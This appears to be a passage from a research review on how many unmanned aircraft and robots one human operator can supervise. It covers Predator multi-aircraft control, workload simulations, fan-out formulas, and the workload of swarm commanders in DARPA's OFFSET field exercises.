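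The NATO study that Singer quoted is also unidentified. It called the goal of one operator controlling several vehicles "at best, very ambitious, and, at worst, improbable to achieve". A NATO task group with members from seven countries was working on the subject in those years, partly to improve the ratio of operators to vehicles. The introduction and conclusions of its report appeared separately as Draper, Reising and Taylor's *Two Chapters of Technical Report* (2006).

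The introduction treats moving from three operators per vehicle to one operator for three vehicles as a design problem that would probably require intelligent help and several levels of automation. It also notes that delays in the data link can make direct steering impossible, and that limited bandwidth can leave the operator looking at the scene as if through a keyhole. If the link fails, the operator cannot notice or respond to trouble. People who rely almost entirely on automation also lose their skills, so an abnormal situation overloads them.

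As a remedy, Draper and colleagues describe software that would share supervision with the operator and change the division of labour as the situation changed. They warn that automation is brittle, because designers fix its rules in advance and cannot foresee every circumstance. They therefore recommend high levels of automation for rigid, predictable tasks and advise against them for command decisions in changing conditions.

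These reservations are compatible with the verdict Singer quoted. But whether the goal was "improbable" depends on what the operator has to do with the vehicles. By the time Singer's essay appeared in January 2009, one US Air Force pilot had already controlled four Predators in flight.

### Four Predators in the air

The U.S. Air Force called its system multi-aircraft control. According to its *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*, a test unit flew two Predators with one pilot over southern Nevada on 12 and 13 September 2005, and four on 14 and 15 September. The unit had spent six months preparing training and safety plans. Each aircraft had its own sensor operator, who could keep collecting images while the pilot was busy with another.

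The system let the pilot attack a target with one Predator while the other three flew nearby on standby. This is much easier than flying four separate missions, because three of the aircraft need little attention for long periods. The unit's commander said his pilots were impressed with the controls and the situation awareness the system gave them, but the unit had not yet begun to evaluate what the system could do in operations.

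The Air Force declared the system operational in March 2006, and a crew used it for the first time on a mission over Iraq. *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* (Dumboski, 2006) reports that by July the 15th Reconnaissance Squadron was training its pilots on live missions. They had started with one and two aircraft, moved up to three, and expected to reach four by January 2007. The squadron's director of operations said the system produced more flights per pilot and per ground station. The gain per station mattered because the squadron could have only a limited number of stations.

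Some of the pilot's work moved to the sensor operators. In *Expanding Creech UAV Capabilities*, an undated report in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Lieutenant General Donald Hoffman said that sensor operators could handle simple jobs, such as watching a site, once the aircraft had arrived. The pilot could easily take over if the mission called for an air strike. At that time the Air Force had one console at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada from which a pilot could handle four Predators.

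McGrogan and Schneider were less confident that a pilot could take over in an emergency. In the arrangement they describe, a sensor operator receives an altitude and a block of airspace and directs the aircraft within it. The sensor operator lacks a pilot's full training, and a pilot who takes over may not know enough about that aircraft or its mission. The problem grows with each additional aircraft because the pilot also has to keep up with another sensor operator.

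Sharing a pilot also saved fewer people than the phrase "one pilot, four aircraft" suggests. Four Predators with separate crews need four pilots and four sensor operators, eight people in all. With one shared pilot they need five, a reduction of 37.5 percent. In general, *n* aircraft need *n* + 1 people instead of 2*n*, so the reduction is always less than half. If each aircraft also keeps its own mission intelligence coordinator, as McGrogan and Schneider assume, the total falls from twelve to nine, a reduction of a quarter.

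These sums assume that every aircraft can share a pilot all the time. McGrogan and Schneider also simulated a fleet in which some aircraft had missions so demanding that they needed their own pilot. Compared with one pilot per aircraft, the Air Force needed 45 percent fewer pilots when each could fly up to two aircraft, 60 percent fewer with up to three and 67 percent fewer with up to four. Most of the reduction came from adding the second aircraft, and the fourth added only seven percentage points. The simulation assumed that pilots could cope with any number of aircraft up to the limit, and a second model tested that assumption.

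### A threshold of 60

That second model was a computer simulation, run without pilots at the controls, that estimated a Predator pilot's workload from minute to minute. McGrogan and Schneider built it at AFIT in 2011 from an earlier study of Predator crews and discussions with ten experienced pilots of the North Dakota Air National Guard.

This model, like the Predator model of Wickens, Bagnall and colleagues, adds penalties for conflicting tasks to the demands of the tasks themselves. It is a numerical form of multiple-resource theory. McGrogan and Schneider chose it partly because a later paper on the Illinois research had found that it predicted an improvement in performance that the other theories did not.

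The penalties for overlapping tasks rise quickly. One flying task usually scores below 20. When two overlapped in the simulation, the total reached 57 in one case and 70 in another, and at least half of each total came from conflict between the tasks. With three overlapping tasks, it reached 131. Radio calls and chat messages added short, sharp peaks because they arrived at random while the pilot was already doing something else.

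To decide how much was too much, McGrogan and Schneider simulated 12 hours of demanding surveillance with one aircraft, such as following a vehicle or watching over troops in a firefight. Pilots had told them that this work absorbed all their attention and forced them to pass some tasks to others. Workload stayed below 58.3 for 90 percent of the simulated time. They rounded this up to 60 and called it the saturation threshold. (The scale differs from that of the 2011 Predator model described earlier, in which 60 was the highest possible score.)

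The threshold of 60 is therefore a comparison with a hard mission in a single aircraft. Long periods above it suggest that the pilot will have to delay or skip some tasks, although reaching 60 does not in itself mean failure. The next table gives the results for simulated shifts of roughly two and a half to four hours, first with quiet surveillance throughout and then with one aircraft busy for about half an hour.

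| Aircraft per pilot | Time above 60, quiet shift | Highest workload, quiet shift | Time above 60, one busy period | Highest workload, one busy period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 33 | 2.6% | 107 |
| 2 | 0% | 60 | 5.9% | 179 |
| 3 | 4.6% | 188 | 18.0% | 234 |
| 4 | 21.5% | 385 | 29.3% | 351 |

A pilot could manage two quiet aircraft and still had no task to do for nearly 35 percent of the shift. With four, the pilot's workload was above the threshold more than a fifth of the time, although nothing unusual had happened. Once one aircraft became busy, workload regularly went above 100. McGrogan and Schneider judged that a pilot could handle at most two aircraft if a busy period of half an hour might occur, and that even two could be hard to sustain if it lasted longer.

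The figures for four aircraft also include long, easy periods at the start and end of the shift, when pilots brief one another. A pilot taking over an aircraft needs about nine minutes for the briefing and another eight to check its systems. Pilots must do this for each aircraft in turn, so a handover of four takes more than an hour. When McGrogan and Schneider removed the briefings from another simulated shift with four aircraft, the share of time above the threshold was 36 percent.

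Workload was much higher when two aircraft were busy at once. In one simulated period with two aircraft, one on demanding surveillance and the other with an emergency, workload never fell below the threshold. With four aircraft, two of them busy, some peaks reached about ten times the threshold. McGrogan and Schneider concluded that a pilot with two busy aircraft would have to attend to one and neglect the other.

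Nobody could experience a workload of 385, since overloaded pilots drop or postpone tasks. The model assumes that the pilot starts every task the moment it arrives, never asks for help and never makes a mistake. The highest peaks therefore show how many demands arrive together, but are of little use for predicting how well the pilot would perform. The peaks also depend partly on chance. The highest peak with four aircraft came in the quiet shift because several routine tasks happened to coincide.

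In other respects the model underestimates the pilot's workload. It leaves out the effort of remembering what each aircraft is doing and planning what comes next. It also counts time without a task as free, though a pilot would use much of it to catch up on the other aircraft. Pilots had confirmed that the results for one aircraft were realistic, but McGrogan and Schneider had no data on human performance with several. The figures for two, three and four aircraft are therefore extrapolations, and the comparison between them is more reliable than any single percentage.

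In both the comparison and the Illinois experiments, the limit comes from tasks that need concentration and happen at the same time. Quiet flying does not set the limit, because automation or a sensor operator can take over much of it. A better autopilot may let a pilot watch more quiet aircraft without making it any easier to deal with two emergencies at once.

### What to do with a busy aircraft

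The Predator system had a partial answer to this problem. The prototype ground station that McGrogan and Schneider describe had two pilot seats, so an on-call pilot could take over one or more aircraft when the first pilot had too much to do. But an emergency leaves no time for a proper briefing. The new pilot could keep the aircraft flying but would know little about the mission, the airspace or the friendly forces nearby.

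The first pilot could hand the busy aircraft to a second pilot, but that gives the hardest job to the person who knows least about it. Handing over the quiet aircraft instead keeps the first pilot where knowledge matters most, though it may require three transfers during a crisis. Either way, a second pilot has to be waiting, which reduces the saving. With one on-call pilot for every four aircraft, the number of seats rises from five to six.

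In 2005 the Air Force had presented the system as a way to give each pilot more firepower, since a pilot could attack with one aircraft while three stood by. According to McGrogan and Schneider, later plans ruled out shared control during a strike, because a pilot distracted by another aircraft might kill friendly troops or civilians. The system then served mainly to reduce the number of pilots needed for quiet missions.

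It is unclear when or why the Air Force stopped using multi-aircraft control on the Predator. McGrogan and Schneider still called the ground station a prototype in March 2011, five years after the Air Force had declared the system operational. Their results offer plausible reasons for abandoning multi-aircraft control, since the Predator's missions could turn busy without warning and the savings shrank with each added aircraft. But no evidence shows that the Air Force stopped for these reasons.

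General Atomics, which makes the MQ-9 Reaper, returned to the idea with a system called Multi-Mission Control. Ball (2019) reports in *Upgraded ISR Capabilities for MQ-9 UAVs Demonstrated* that the company flight-tested it in North Dakota. One pilot controls several aircraft while they travel or carry out surveillance. If one receives a strike mission or more demanding surveillance, the pilot hands it to a separate ground station with its own crew.

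The Predator pilot of 2005 was supposed to fight with one aircraft while keeping control of the other three. The Reaper pilot instead hands an aircraft to a new crew when it needs full attention, so he or she doesn't have to divide attention between a strike and a quiet patrol. The new crew still has to learn the situation quickly, though it has more time to do so in a planned change of mission than in a sudden emergency.

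The company's president said Multi-Mission Control and three other developments would together reduce the number of aircrew by 50 percent. The other three were software that assigns surveillance tasks, a new cockpit, and takeoff and landing by satellite link. The estimate came from the seller, and it does not show how much of the reduction would come from one pilot flying several aircraft.

The saving also depends on how often aircraft are busy at the same time. If each of four aircraft is busy 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need a dedicated crew at once about 5 percent of the time, so one spare crew will usually be enough. If each is busy 30 percent of the time, two or more will need a dedicated crew at once about 35 percent of the time. In war the busy periods are unlikely to be independent, because a battle that occupies one aircraft may well draw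 in others nearby. Several aircraft would then need spare crews at the same time, when few were free.

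## Calculating how many aircraft one person can supervise, 2003 to 2010

The Predator workload model applied to one type of aircraft and one list of tasks. Researchers working on ground robots wanted a general formula for calculating how many vehicles one person can handle from a few measured times. Olsen and Goodrich proposed one in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* in 2003, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) later adapted it to unmanned aircraft.

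### From two times to a number

Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a simple robot crossing a field of trees and rocks. The user gives it a direction and a distance, then can do something else until it has covered that distance or met an obstacle. Neglect time is how long the user can leave a vehicle alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the user must attend to the vehicle each time it needs help, including time spent thinking. Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can handle at the required level of performance.

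Suppose an aircraft can look after itself for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention. Each cycle lasts 140 seconds, and the operator spends 20 of them, or one-seventh, on this aircraft. Seven such aircraft would fill the operator's time completely. In general:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

In the example, one operator can supervise 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7 aircraft. The operator uses the 120 seconds to help six other aircraft for 20 seconds each, and returns to the first just as it needs help again.

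The "+ 1" is the aircraft that the operator is currently helping, which the formula counts as working, but not every vehicle works while it is being helped. *Fan-out*, a 2004 follow-up by Olsen and Wood, compares a car, which moves while the driver steers, with a factory robot, which stands idle while someone sets it up. If an aircraft does nothing useful until the operator has finished with it, only six of the seven are working at any moment.

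Doubling the neglect time to 240 seconds raises the fan-out to 13, and so does halving the interaction time to 10 seconds. In practice, changing one often affects the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for much longer, but the user would need so long to write the instructions that the fan-out would be no higher. A commander who chooses to accept worse performance also gets a longer neglect time, and so a higher fan-out, from the same aircraft and operator.

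### Eighteen robots in a maze

The most direct way to measure fan-out is to give people more and more vehicles until another one no longer improves the result. Olsen and Wood considered this too much work, because each number of vehicles needs many trials. Instead they gave each person 18 simulated robots, more than anyone could use, and counted at regular intervals how many were moving. The average was their estimate of fan-out.

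The robots had to find ten targets in a maze, and people directed them by dragging a goal for each one across the screen. Some of the first participants made little effort and just collected their payment. Olsen and Wood therefore had participants race in groups of eight for cash prizes, and measured much higher fan-outs. The table shows the results for a maze with 35 percent obstacles, a maze with 22 percent, and the denser maze on a smaller display that people had to scroll.

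| What the robot does at an obstacle | Dense maze | Sparser maze | Dense maze, small display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off and keeps trying | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a way around what it can sense | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

The average number of active robots ranged from about one to nine, depending on the robot, the maze and the display. In another test with the simplest robots at their highest speed, it fell to 0.89, meaning people could not keep even one robot moving all the time.

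Slowing those robots to a third of that speed raised the fan-out to 2.54, because a slow robot takes longer to reach an obstacle. People had nearly three times as many robots moving, but the robots covered about the same amount of ground. The number of active robots multiplied by their speed setting was about 8.0 for the fast robots and 7.6 for the slow ones.

Neglect time was hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first placed a robot at random and timed how long it kept going without help. The results were too high, because people in the trials stepped in early when they saw a dead end ahead or did not trust the robot to get around a small obstacle. Olsen and Wood then switched to measuring the time from a command until the robot stopped making progress or received a new command. Fan-out therefore depends on trust as well as engineering, and an armed force that buys a better autopilot will gain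 little if its operators keep checking on it.

Olsen and Wood tested the formula by dividing average active time by fan-out to estimate interaction time. The estimate should be the same for all three types of robot because they had the same controls. On the large display, the estimates matched within statistical error. On the small display, they rose by 25 to 46 percent, as expected with worse controls, but the estimate for the simplest robots no longer matched the others. With barely one robot moving, people mostly entered commands and did little planning. The formula is therefore less reliable close to manual control.

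Olsen and Wood also expected interaction time to grow with the number of robots. A person with many robots has to decide which one needs help next and then recall what it was doing. An interaction time measured with one aircraft will therefore usually be too short for a team of seven, which makes the predicted fan-out too high.

### Adding the time that aircraft wait

The example with seven aircraft works only if they need help one after another, exactly on schedule. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) explains that the operator must also respond to every request immediately, never sit idle while a vehicle needs help, and always choose the right vehicle. Because real operators do none of this reliably, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added wait time, the time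 an aircraft that needs attention goes without it.

An aircraft may wait for three reasons:

- The operator has turned to it but still has to work out what it was doing, find the problem and decide on a solution. Meanwhile the aircraft may keep flying the wrong course.
- The operator is busy with another aircraft, so this one is in a queue.
- The operator has lost situation awareness and does not know that the aircraft needs help.

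Cummings and Mitchell print the revised formula as follows:

FO = NT / (IT(WTI) + WT) + 1

FO is fan-out, NT is neglect time and IT is interaction time. WTI is the wait during the interaction. The brackets around it show that interaction time already includes this wait, along with the time needed to reorient to an aircraft, and do not mean multiplication. WT is the sum of waits in queues and waits caused by lost situation awareness.

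If each aircraft in the example waits 20 seconds before the operator turns to it, the calculation becomes 120 ÷ (20 + 20) + 1 = 4. The estimate falls from seven to four, even though the aircraft fly as well as before and each still needs only 20 seconds of help.

The revised formula is better understood as a penalty for slow service than as an account of the operator's time, because it counts some of that time twice. Time is lost when the operator overlooks a problem and does nothing. But while an aircraft waits in a queue, the operator is working on another one, and the formula has already counted those seconds as interaction time for the second aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more cautious upper limit, not an exact prediction.

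Waiting time also depends on the number of aircraft, which is what the formula is supposed to find, so a wait measured with one team size cannot simply be used for another. Suppose neglect and interaction times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with averages of 120 and 20 seconds. By a standard queueing calculation, an aircraft then waits about 11 seconds on average if the operator has four aircraft, and about 32 seconds with seven.

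### Problems that nobody noticed

Cummings and Mitchell measured the three waits in a simulated attack on air defences. Twelve people each supervised four identical aircraft that flew independently of one another. Most had military and piloting experience, but none had operated unmanned aircraft in service. The aircraft started with assigned routes and targets, and the operator had to change the plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, arm and fire the weapons. Each person completed one half-hour session with seven changes of plan and another with 13.

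Three people used each of four displays. One showed the schedule as a table and another as a coloured timeline. A third added warnings of busy periods and suggested changes to avoid them. With the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

Lost situation awareness caused the most waiting, accounting for 63 percent of all wait time in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Some operators forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling over its target, and others let an aircraft fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it. Queues caused the least waiting on average.

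In the harder session, including the waits lowered the predicted number of aircraft one person could supervise by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display. The number fell by 36 percent even when the computer armed and fired the weapons. Automation had removed much of the operator's work, but the operator still had to notice when a plan had gone wrong.

The display with suggestions harmed operators' performance. Each suggestion removed one conflict from the schedule but could create another later. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a second paper by Cummings and Mitchell on the same experiment, reports that operators became fixated on perfecting the whole schedule. They tried to prevent future overload and neglected aircraft that needed help immediately, and queues built up late in the session. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these operators were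 not effectively controlling even their four aircraft.

The second paper also found signs of automation bias among the people who had only a veto over firing, the group with the smallest fall in predicted capacity. An operator who lets the computer fire without checking saves time, so the formula predicts that they can supervise more aircraft, but it has no term for mistaken attacks.

Several features of the experiment limit what can be concluded from the percentages. Only three people used each display, so one unusually good or bad operator could change a result considerably. Cummings and Mitchell also counted situation awareness as lost whenever an aircraft needed help and the operator was doing nothing else, but the operator might have seen the problem and been thinking about it. The simulation compressed a mission of several hours into 30 minutes, so problems arose faster than they would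 on a real mission, while people still thought at their normal speed. A slower mission would leave more neglect time between interactions and might let one person supervise more aircraft. It would also give operators more time to become bored, which Cummings and Mitchell list as another cause of lost situation awareness.

### How busy an operator can be

A simpler approach is to limit the operator's utilisation, which is the share of time spent actively working on a task. Cummings and Mitchell cite several earlier studies, including one on air traffic controllers, in which performance fell significantly once utilisation passed 70 percent.

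The basic formula for fan-out leaves no such margin, because it assumes the operator is busy 100 percent of the time. Utilisation is roughly the number of aircraft divided by the fan-out, so in the example five aircraft keep the operator busy for 71 percent of the time and four for 57 percent. To stay below 70 percent, the operator can supervise at most four. The revised formula also gave four, but only because the example assumed a wait of 20 seconds.

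Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, connected the two approaches. In their experiment, busier operators left vehicles waiting longer. A computer simulation that included this relationship reproduced the experimental results more closely and made better predictions for other teams of vehicles. This makes a gradual decline more plausible than a sudden collapse at 70 percent, because each extra aircraft adds work and delays the operator in reaching the others.

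Low utilisation can mean either that everything is going well or that the operator has missed something. An operator who has overlooked three aircraft in trouble is not working on any of them, and so appears to have time to spare.

An operator may also be able to handle more aircraft than it makes sense to provide. Cummings and colleagues tied the number of aircraft to the cost of a mission in *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (2007). The operator misses targets if there are too few aircraft, while too many increase fuel use and delays. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* gives two to four aircraft as the best number for a simulated attack mission, with performance significantly worse beyond about five. These numbers depend on how much weight is given to a missed target. If misses count heavily, an extra aircraft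 may be worth having even though the operator sometimes neglects it.

### Limits of 16, 7 and 4

By 2010, studies had produced several different limits. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft* used some of them to estimate how many unmanned support craft an astronaut could control on a journey to the outer solar system decades from now. Nobody had published research on that job, so the paper drew on studies of air traffic controllers and unmanned aircraft. It concluded that one person could control 16 craft when only choosing destinations, 7 in moderately complex work, and 4 when the craft were complex and varied.

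Such a spread is unsurprising given the fan-out formula. A fan-out of 16 requires a neglect time 15 times as long as the interaction time, while a fan-out of 7 requires 6 times and a fan-out of 4 requires 3 times. This ratio is much higher for a missile that needs only a new target than for an aircraft with demanding controls, so the same person could have a limit of 16, 7 or 4 depending on the machine.

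The individual numbers are less solid than they look, because each comes from a separate study.

| Limit | Study behind it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight | Another review of the same study put the limit at 12 |
| 7 | Cummings and Mitchell's revised formula | The people in the experiment had four aircraft |
| 4 | Ruff, Narayanan and Draper's experiment | Nobody tried more than four aircraft |

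Cummings and Guerlain reported the missile study in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). According to the Defense Intelligence Agency, they assumed that an operator can change only one missile's orders at a time, and measured the share of the session spent making changes. The agency took the result to be 16 missiles, but *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* lists 12, and 12 also fits the drop in performance at 16 described earlier.

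The agency also wrongly linked the lower limits to mixing different aircraft. It wrote that Cummings and Mitchell had done this, but their four aircraft were all alike, as were those in Ruff's experiment. The three limits are therefore evidence that harder tasks reduce the number of aircraft one person can supervise, but they don't show how mixing aircraft affects it.

An air traffic control experiment that the agency describes supports the point about difficulty more directly. Brookings and colleagues gave eight military controllers 6, 12 or 18 simulated aircraft. In another session they kept the number at 12 but made the work harder, for instance by changing the mix of arrivals and departures or having pilots miss instructions. Performance tended to decline as the work became more complex, but not as the number of aircraft rose.

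### Mixed fleets and aircraft that affect one another

Both formulas treat all vehicles as alike. A mixed fleet has no single neglect time or interaction time, and switching between different aircraft may take longer than switching between similar ones. Nehme and Cummings simulated an operator supervising mixed teams and found that the effect of mixing vehicles depended largely on how busy the operator was. Replacing some vehicles with others that needed less attention could improve performance if the operator helped them in a suitable order.

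The calculation also assumes that the aircraft are independent of one another. Two aircraft that share airspace can come into conflict, and a delay to one may disrupt the timing of another. Three aircraft form three pairs, six form 15, and 12 form 66, so the number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of aircraft. In a later experiment, reported in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, operators managed three aircraft fairly comfortably but had more difficulty with over six, mainly because of the growing number of interactions between them. If each new aircraft lengthens the interaction time of all the others, a limit calculated from a single aircraft will be too high.

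### When several aircraft need help at once

Averages also hide changes in demand. Suppose an operator has six of the aircraft in the example, one fewer than the basic formula allows. Then the weather worsens or the mission becomes more complicated, and neglect time drops from 120 seconds to 40. Each aircraft now needs 20 seconds of help every minute, so the six together need 120 seconds per minute. The formula now allows only three aircraft, but all six are already in the air, and the operator falls further behind with every cycle.

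Simultaneous problems can overwhelm an operator even when the average demand on the operator's attention stays the same. *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* (2006) distinguishes this average demand from the bottlenecks that arise when several robots need help at once. If four aircraft call for help together and each takes 20 seconds, the operator starts on the second after 20 seconds, the third after 40 and the fourth after 60. If each aircraft will be lost unless the operator attends to it within 30 seconds, the operator reaches only two in time.

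The number of aircraft an operator can reach in time is the permitted delay divided by the interaction time, plus one, rounded down. Neglect time does not appear in this calculation, so a better autopilot does not help once several aircraft are in trouble. The basic formula would still give seven aircraft if the averages over the whole mission remained at 120 seconds of neglect and 20 seconds of interaction.

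An operator can reduce the damage by helping the most urgent aircraft first. Because a late response to an urgent task can be catastrophic, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) studied how a computer might work out where the operator's attention would do the most good, in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*. But prioritizing does not give the operator more time, so if enough aircraft are in danger, some still wait too long.

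None of these experiments included an enemy who adapted to the operator. Cummings and Mitchell's simulation had threat areas that moved or appeared without warning, but the researchers had fixed the number of changes in advance. A real enemy can choose when to attack, and can jam or shoot at several aircraft together, so that they can be left alone for less time and all need help at once. A number calculated from quiet flights or chance problems is therefore a poor guide to how many aircraft one person can supervise in a battle.

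### One order for several aircraft

The formula's limit applies to the number of things that need separate attention, and each of these can be a group of aircraft. If a group of four can carry on by itself for 120 seconds after one 20-second order, the basic formula allows seven groups, or 28 aircraft. With groups of 100, it would allow 700. The Defense Intelligence Agency made the same observation about swarms, writing that the number of swarms replaces the number of vehicles. Operators in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* used a version of this method, directing teams of aircraft while automation handled some of the interactions within each team.

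The limit applies again whenever aircraft in a group need individual help. If each of the 28 aircraft had one problem every half hour that took the operator a minute to solve, those problems alone would occupy 28 of every 30 minutes, leaving almost no time to direct the groups. Grouping therefore works best when the aircraft can deal with their own faults and conflicts, or when the commander can accept losing a few.

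A person may also need to consider each decision about force separately. If that person must examine each target for 20 seconds before approving an attack, they can approve at most 180 attacks an hour, however many aircraft the group has.

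## From steering each aircraft to giving orders to a group, 2006 to 2026

An order to a group saves work only if software can decide which aircraft goes where. Otherwise the operator still has to plan every route and coordinate the aircraft by hand. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two robots pushing a box by its corners, where the operator has to keep switching between them to hold the box straight. With delegation, the operator states the task and software works out the details.

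### How an operator delegates a search

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested delegation on a large scale in OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme that ran from 2017 to 2021. In one of its two systems, called CCAST, a "swarm commander" wears a virtual-reality headset and looks down on a model of a town. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, describe how the commander gives orders. A search of a building goes roughly as follows:

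1. Before the mission, the team writes a plan in phases. It can try the plan out on simulated vehicles, as *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) explains.
2. During the mission, the commander points to a building and chooses a task from a menu, such as surveying the outside walls.
3. Software called the dispatcher picks vehicles that are nearby and carry the right cameras. The commander can instead name a group, or pick vehicles one by one.
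4. The commander accepts the suggested settings or changes them, then starts the task.
5. Each vehicle plans its own route. When an aircraft's battery runs low, another can take its place.
6. The commander watches progress and can stop the task or call vehicles home.

The tasks on the menu resemble plays in a team sport. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed this "playbook" approach to automation in the 2000s. A team that has practised a play needs only a short call to start it, and the person who calls it can still change the details. Julie Adams, the Oregon State University roboticist who led the CCAST workload study, made the same comparison in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*. She said the commander selects a play and makes minor adjustments, like a quarterback.

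A playbook helps less when no play fits the situation. One CCAST commander said that running a prepared plan took little work, but that there was no real way to change its structure when new threats appeared. The commander then had to create new orders by hand during the mission.

Experiments generally support the idea that commanding a group is less work than steering its members. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, cites research in which manual control produced the highest workload. It also cites some methods of group control under which workload did not change significantly with the size of the swarm. The reduction in workload can be modest, however. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people moved a flock of robots either by direct remote control or with the help of a robot that herded the flock like a sheepdog.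 Their average workload rating on a 21-point scale was 11.87 without the helper and 9.66 with it. With the helper, they no longer had to steer continuously, but they still had to watch the shape of the flock and decide when to change the command.

### Approval and veto

Designers of a delegation interface also have to decide what the software does if the operator does nothing. It waits if it needs the operator's approval, but goes ahead if the operator has only a right of veto.

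An operator who must approve every proposal spends time on each one. Replacing approval with a veto saves all of that time only if the operator lets proposals through unchecked. An operator who examines every proposal before deciding whether to object works just as hard as one who must approve them.

When the operator is overloaded, proposals pile up and aircraft wait if each action needs approval, whereas with a veto the aircraft keep working but mistakes go through. In the experiments described earlier, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper found that operators did better with approval, and Cummings and Mitchell found signs of automation bias among people who had 30 seconds to veto an attack.

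A veto also depends on current information. During one period of network trouble, a CCAST commander estimated that the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date. "We were flying blind," the commander told Adams and colleagues. With that delay, a 30-second veto window would have expired before the commander saw what the vehicle was doing. Requiring approval would not have corrected the display, but the vehicle would have waited for an answer.

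A single system can use both designs, and CCAST did something close to this. A new search normally started only when the commander gave the order. Vehicles that got in one another's way tried to sort out the problem themselves, and the commander could step in if they failed. This division is sensible because a poor detour wastes a few minutes and the commander can correct it. The case for requiring approval is much stronger for attacks, even if targets escape while the software waits, because an attack on the wrong person cannot be undone.

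### What CODE and OFFSET tried

DARPA's CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) dealt with aircraft that an enemy might cut off from their operator. It aimed to add software to existing unmanned aircraft so that a group could find, follow and attack targets together under one supervisor, with very little communication. In tests in Arizona in 2018 and 2019, real aircraft flew with simulated ones and continued their missions after losing communications and satellite navigation.

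A supervisor who has lost contact with the aircraft cannot approve or veto their actions, so the aircraft must wait, return to base or act on authority they received in advance. CODE is therefore mainly relevant to lost communication, which Singer had listed as a separate reason for giving machines more authority.

OFFSET dealt more directly with large numbers of vehicles. Its teams used small ground robots and multi-rotor aircraft in the US Army's mock training towns. Those in the CCAST fleet cost between about $750 and $3,900 each. The vehicles had to find their way between buildings, trees and power lines, gather information, locate a valuable target and secure it. Printed tags stood for people, explosives, clues and other objects. Some tags could disable a vehicle by radio, and some could be overcome only by several vehicles acting together.

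The number of vehicles per person rose quickly. According to Taranta and colleagues, a team of two controlled 50 aircraft in an earlier project directed by the same programme manager. In November 2021 their system, built by Northrop Grumman for OFFSET, let one user control 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. A commander and an engineer worked beside the user, so the ratio of vehicles to users overstates the reduction in staff.

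Taranta and colleagues call their system a swarm but add that "multi-robot system" is more accurate. Much of the coordination in OFFSET came from plans and assignments, and only part of it from vehicles reacting to their neighbours. This helps the person in charge, because an assigned group has a known task and known members.

### One person and 100 robots

Adams and colleagues measured the workload of the CCAST commanders at OFFSET's last field exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. There were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system. The data come from 12 shifts. Four took place in a hotel conference room with simulated vehicles because it was raining. In the other eight, the team had between 27 and 140 real vehicles ready and often added simulated ones.

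A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone picked up speech, and a meter measured the noise in the room. Neural networks converted these signals into estimates of mental, physical, listening and speaking workload. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so an existing model estimated visual workload. Every five seconds the algorithm combined the five estimates into a score from 0 to 100, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload.

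Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1 percent) reached that threshold. Adams and colleagues report 3.2 percent, apparently because they divided by the number of normal scores instead of the total. At one score every five seconds, this is about half an hour of overload in 17 hours, spread over eight of the 12 shifts.

Some periods were harder than the average. On 16 November the team had to impress a large group of visitors by launching everything at once and keeping as many vehicles moving as possible. In the first 35 minutes, 16 percent of the scores were in the overload range, and the share fell to about 5 percent after the visitors left.

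The commander kept giving orders during these overloads. A mass launch usually leaves many vehicles blocking one another, and a commander would normally wait for them to clear on their own. With visitors watching, this commander stepped in early and created new tasks to get the vehicles moving. The day's longest overload lasted three minutes and 35 seconds and came after the visitors had left, while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active, disabled or in need of new batteries.

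The exercise's longest overload came the following day and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The mobile network kept failing, and the commander was trying to send orders through a malfunctioning system to 30 simulated vehicles, far fewer than the maximum. On the last day, when two commanders shared 140 real vehicles, the one whose workload the team measured never reached the threshold.

Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions despite the overloads. One commander did not feel overload had affected performance. The other felt "red lined" when unable to trust the software to choose vehicles. This commander once had to pick simulated aircraft by hand from a list of real and simulated ones, knowing that a mistake could launch a real aircraft near the safety crew.

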